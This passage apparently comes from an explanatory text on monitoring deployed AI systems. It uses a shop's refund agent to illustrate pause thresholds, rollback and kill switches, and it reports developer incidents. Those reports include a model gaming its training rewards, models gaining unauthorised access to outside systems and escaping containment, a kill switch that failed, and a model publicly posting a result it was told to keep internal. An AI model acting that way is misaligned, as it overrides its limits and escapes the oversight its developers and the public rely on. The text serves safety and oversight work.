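The approval covers only a cap of $50. With a cap of $100, the same 116 refunds could cost $11,600, and the owner would have to refuse.

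## Watching a released system and acting when safeguards fail

The owner approved the refund agent based on a forecast, and much of what that forecast relied on can change after release. Fraudsters may find a new trick, or the supplier may update the model. The approval is therefore provisional, and the shop has to keep checking that the conditions behind it still hold. The shop also needs a quick way to stop the agent and someone with the authority to do so.

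### Finding the failures

The refund tool logs every conversation, every verdict from the checker and every payment, but nobody can read a million conversations a year. The agent pays about 110 refunds a day without a clerk's approval, so each working day the clerk re-examines ten of them at random. Each takes eight minutes, and the total of 80 minutes just fits into the clerk's day.

A sample this small can reveal a surge. Suppose a new trick adds 40 wrongful refunds a day, so that 40 of 150 payments are wrongful. A clerk who checks ten payments a day and recognises only half of the wrongful ones has a 76% chance of finding at least one on the first day, and a 94% chance by the second. But the sample is almost useless for counting rare failures. The shop forecast up to 116 wrongful refunds a year, or about one in 350 payments. At that rate, the clerk would find three or four a year. The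 shop therefore also runs a program that compares every refund with evidence that arrives later, such as the courier's final delivery record.

The shop will learn about false positives from unprompted complaints, because honest customers who can't get a refund will complain. Dishonest customers who got a refund will keep quiet, so the shop will learn very little about misses this way.

Developers of general-purpose models have the same difficulty, and some pay people to report misses. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers. Participants try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions, and partial successes earn less. An average of more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic also hires firms to look for jailbreaks on black markets. If criminals were paying more than the bounty, people who found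 a jailbreak would have a reason to sell it to them, and a lack of reports to the bounty programme would no longer be reassuring.

### A monthly count that triggers a pause

As with the yearly limit, the shop decides in advance how many wrongful refunds will make it act.

The limit of $10,000 a year equals 200 wrongful refunds of $50, or 16.7 a month. The forecast of 116 a year is 9.7 a month. Suppose the later evidence exposes half of all wrongful refunds. The shop would then find an average of 4.8 a month if the forecast is right, and 8.3 if losses are exactly at the limit. The shop can estimate the share exposed by having its fraud investigators make false claims and checking how many of the successful ones the program flags.

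The count will vary by chance even when nothing has changed. If wrongful refunds occur independently and the shop finds λ of them in an average month, then:

chance of finding exactly k in a month = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

This is the Poisson distribution. Adding up the chances for every k from 8 or from 10 upwards gives the last two columns of this table:

| Wrongful refunds a month | Average number found | Chance of finding 8 or more | Chance of finding 10 or more |
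|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 (the forecast) | 4.8 | 12% | 3% |
| 16.7 (at the limit) | 8.3 | 59% | 33% |
| 33.3 (twice the limit) | 16.7 | 99% | 97% |

The shop sets a warning level of 8 and a pause level of 10. At 8, the clerk looks for a pattern in the cases while the agent keeps working. At 10, the agent needs approval for every payment. If the forecast is right, the shop will pause the agent needlessly about once every three years. If losses are running at twice the limit, the shop will almost certainly pause it after the first month, having lost about $1,700.

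The monthly count could miss losses slightly above the limit for some time, so the shop also pauses if it finds 100 wrongful refunds within a year, which would imply 200 in all. It pauses immediately if even one refund goes out without passing the checker, because that shows some route lacks a layer, and nobody knows how many more claims will arrive that way.

### Pausing, rolling back and withdrawing

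During a pause, the agent can still answer questions and draft refunds, but a clerk has to approve all 200 refund requests a day. That would take nearly 27 hours, and the shop has one clerk. Unless the shop has arranged extra staff, the manager will be reluctant to order a pause and eager to end it. Lowering the cap to $20 is a milder step and would leave 16 hours of work a day.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version. It works if a change introduced the fault, but not if fraudsters have found a weakness that was there all along. Developers can also roll back training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. It resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

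A developer can also withdraw the system, taking it out of service altogether. This is the surest remedy for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it isn't possible once people have downloaded the weights.

A pause needs conditions for ending it as well as for starting it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside security tests. It paused such tests of unreleased models, and resumed them once the outside testers had agreed to practices including isolated test environments and live monitoring. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of the training has restarted, but some environments stay off until a person has reviewed them. Resuming in parts is sensible because other work can continue without anyone having to treat an unresolved problem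 as solved.

Developers also need to be able to stop a system quickly. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Nearly all of the delay came after detection, so a better monitor would hardly have shortened it.

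OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built an off switch into a particular program. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too. The shop can build its refund tool the same way, so that it requests permission before every payment and pays nothing if it gets no answer.

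OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until October 1 while it closed the gap. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was its second pause in three months.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a whole cycle of this kind, from release to pause and back. The model in question could work on a problem for very long periods without help, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI proceeded as follows:

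1. It gave the model to a limited group inside the company and monitored how they used it.
2. The model went beyond the limits set for it, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. Earlier models tended to give up when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying.
3. OpenAI paused access.
4. It turned the incidents into new tests, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.
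5. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, having found that its models were worse at this in long sessions.
6. It built a monitor that follows a whole session. If the session seems to be heading past a limit, the monitor pauses it and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
7. It replayed a small number of the past cases with the new safeguards in place.
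8. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

The change in the sixth step matters most for other systems. Most agent safeguards check one action at a time, so a model working for days can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. The shop's tool applies a simple version of the same idea when it adds up a customer's refunds over 30 days.

In the replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity, but it gave no figures. A replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did before, so a clean replay may only mean that the model behaved better that time. Because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, catching them is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure. OpenAI also saw no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after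 access returned, which is more useful evidence, although it could see only what the monitor noticed.

The incidents did little damage because few people had access and OpenAI was watching. If it had relied on its tests and released the model widely, the same failures would have reached many more people before anyone could respond. OpenAI deliberately made the new safeguards cautious at first and has since been reducing needless interruptions. This is the right order when nobody yet knows how often the model will misbehave.

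### From research to public release

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal security tests in July 2026, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards since then. It divides a model's life into three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

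| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Ordinary work by employees | The model's own training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Any use by individuals and organisations | The model's own training, classifiers and later investigation of users |

OpenAI relies on isolation at first because it doesn't yet trust a new model's training to prevent harm. Research can also involve unusually many agents, in one case 10,000 on a single mathematical problem, and no person reviews each of their actions. Once employees start using the model for work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation gives little protection. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before employees start using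 the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the company's monitors can detect unsafe actions.

After public release, AI agents and human investigators search for users who misuse the model. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter reading one conversation can't do. Anthropic has had less success using later review to find weapons jailbreaks, and in February it reported giving this work lower priority because the results hadn't been actionable enough. Finding a suspicious customer is a different task from finding an unknown weakness in a classifier, so these results don't conflict.

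EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, and that it has kept some models back, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because its work on meeting its own safety standards was unfinished. OpenAI keeps testing its isolated environments by having its own models try to escape, and it doesn't claim that these environments are impossible to breach.

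### Repairing safeguards after a new jailbreak

When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the developer can make a quick, crude repair or a slower, more precise one. If convincing fake photos became common, the shop could send every claim with a photo to the clerk that same afternoon, though many honest customers would have to wait. Training the checker to recognise the fakes might take weeks but would inconvenience fewer people. The shop could do the first immediately and the second when it was ready.

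When deciding how to respond to a jailbreak and how quickly, Anthropic considers whether the jailbreak is publicly known, how well it works and on how many questions, what each possible fix would take, and how each fix would affect legitimate users. In 2025, the company expected that highly effective public jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days.

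Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. If the 36 days with a working jailbreak were scattered, the gaps between them would keep interrupting such a project, while a single 36-day stretch might be enough for much of it. The time it takes to fix a jailbreak therefore matters as much as the number of jailbreaks. Anthropic also says it would be less confident in its safeguards if a person could get a full plan in one session and then carry on alone.

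By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months. Its bounty participants and outside testers had found others privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest of these, though more slowly than it had hoped. The delays are worrying because the next jailbreak might become public before Anthropic hears of it.

### Reporting incidents

OpenAI's incident response plan covers problems found through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. According to OpenAI, staff first decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. They then contain it, look for the root cause, work out how far it spread, and check whether the law requires a report.

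Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities and fifteen to report serious harm, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web gives these deadlines in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, which covers an incident that OpenAI did not disclose at first. The article cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks. OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face case as a security incident because it affected another company, and the wiki incident as more like a research finding. The distinction is real, but it leaves the developer to decide which events the deadlines apply to.

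OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, along with reports on six further cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. Employees who think the company was wrong not to disclose a case can take it to senior leadership.

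The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide disclosure standard exists. The Next Web objects that OpenAI has signed the EU code, which sets deadlines. Both points have some merit, since the code covers serious harm and most of the six cases probably fell short of that. Publishing near misses is still valuable because other developers can check for the same weakness before it causes harm. OpenAI now investigates every broken safeguard, whether or not anyone was hurt. The shop should do the same if it finds that the checker was off for an hour and no fraudster noticed.

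Not everyone is satisfied with voluntary disclosure. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped testing environments, and was asking the court to require safeguards.

### When to reopen the decision

OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* commits the company to reassessing its safeguards if new evidence emerges. The conditions the shop's owner recorded cover new capabilities, new attacks and gaps in coverage, but not new uses. If the shop starts selling jewellery, or businesses begin using the agent for bulk returns, the threat model no longer covers everything the agent does, and the shop should reconsider its original decision.

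Anthropic watches for similar changes, including any evidence that attackers need less time with a model than it had assumed. It also regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to two cloud services that offer its models, and checks that the classifiers block the same content on all three. These tests didn't reveal that classifiers were missing from its contractor platforms, which went unnoticed until April 2026. Such a test covers only the routes someone has listed, so the shop should compile its list from the payment records, which include every route that has led to a refund.

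Reopening the decision needn't mean withdrawing the agent. Suppose fraudsters start making 4,000 attempts a year, twice the forecast. At a miss rate of 5.8%, 232 would get past the agent and the checker, costing $11,600 at $50 each. Lowering the cap to $30 would reduce that to $6,960. Larger claims that the clerk wrongly approves would add about $1,700, but the total would be back within the limit. The clerk would also have more requests to review.

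### Failures that nobody can undo

Stopping a system prevents further harm but doesn't undo harm already done. The shop can sometimes recover a wrongful refund, but it can't make a customer's address private again once the agent has sent it to a stranger.

One failure of OpenAI's long-running model was of this sort. The model was supposed to share a research result only inside the company, but it posted it to a public contest on training small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive records in the contest cite the method, including one set by a model from Anthropic. Nobody was hurt, and other researchers benefited. If the model had posted customer records or instructions for a weapon, closing the posting would have been just as ineffective and the consequences far worse.

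Monitoring after release is therefore a poor substitute for limits set beforehand when a single failure can do lasting damage. The shop can learn from ten wrongful refunds in a month because it can afford them. In the earlier example of severe misuse, the developer expected a billion-dollar disaster about once in 53 years, so it can't wait for one and then adjust. It has to base its warning levels on earlier and more frequent signs, such as new universal jailbreaks, suspicious accounts and safeguards found switched off.

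A delay can keep an action reversible for longer. If the refund tool sends each payment at the end of the next working day, the clerk can check the daily sample before the money leaves, and the shop can cancel any wrongful refunds the clerk finds. Customers wait a day longer for their refunds.
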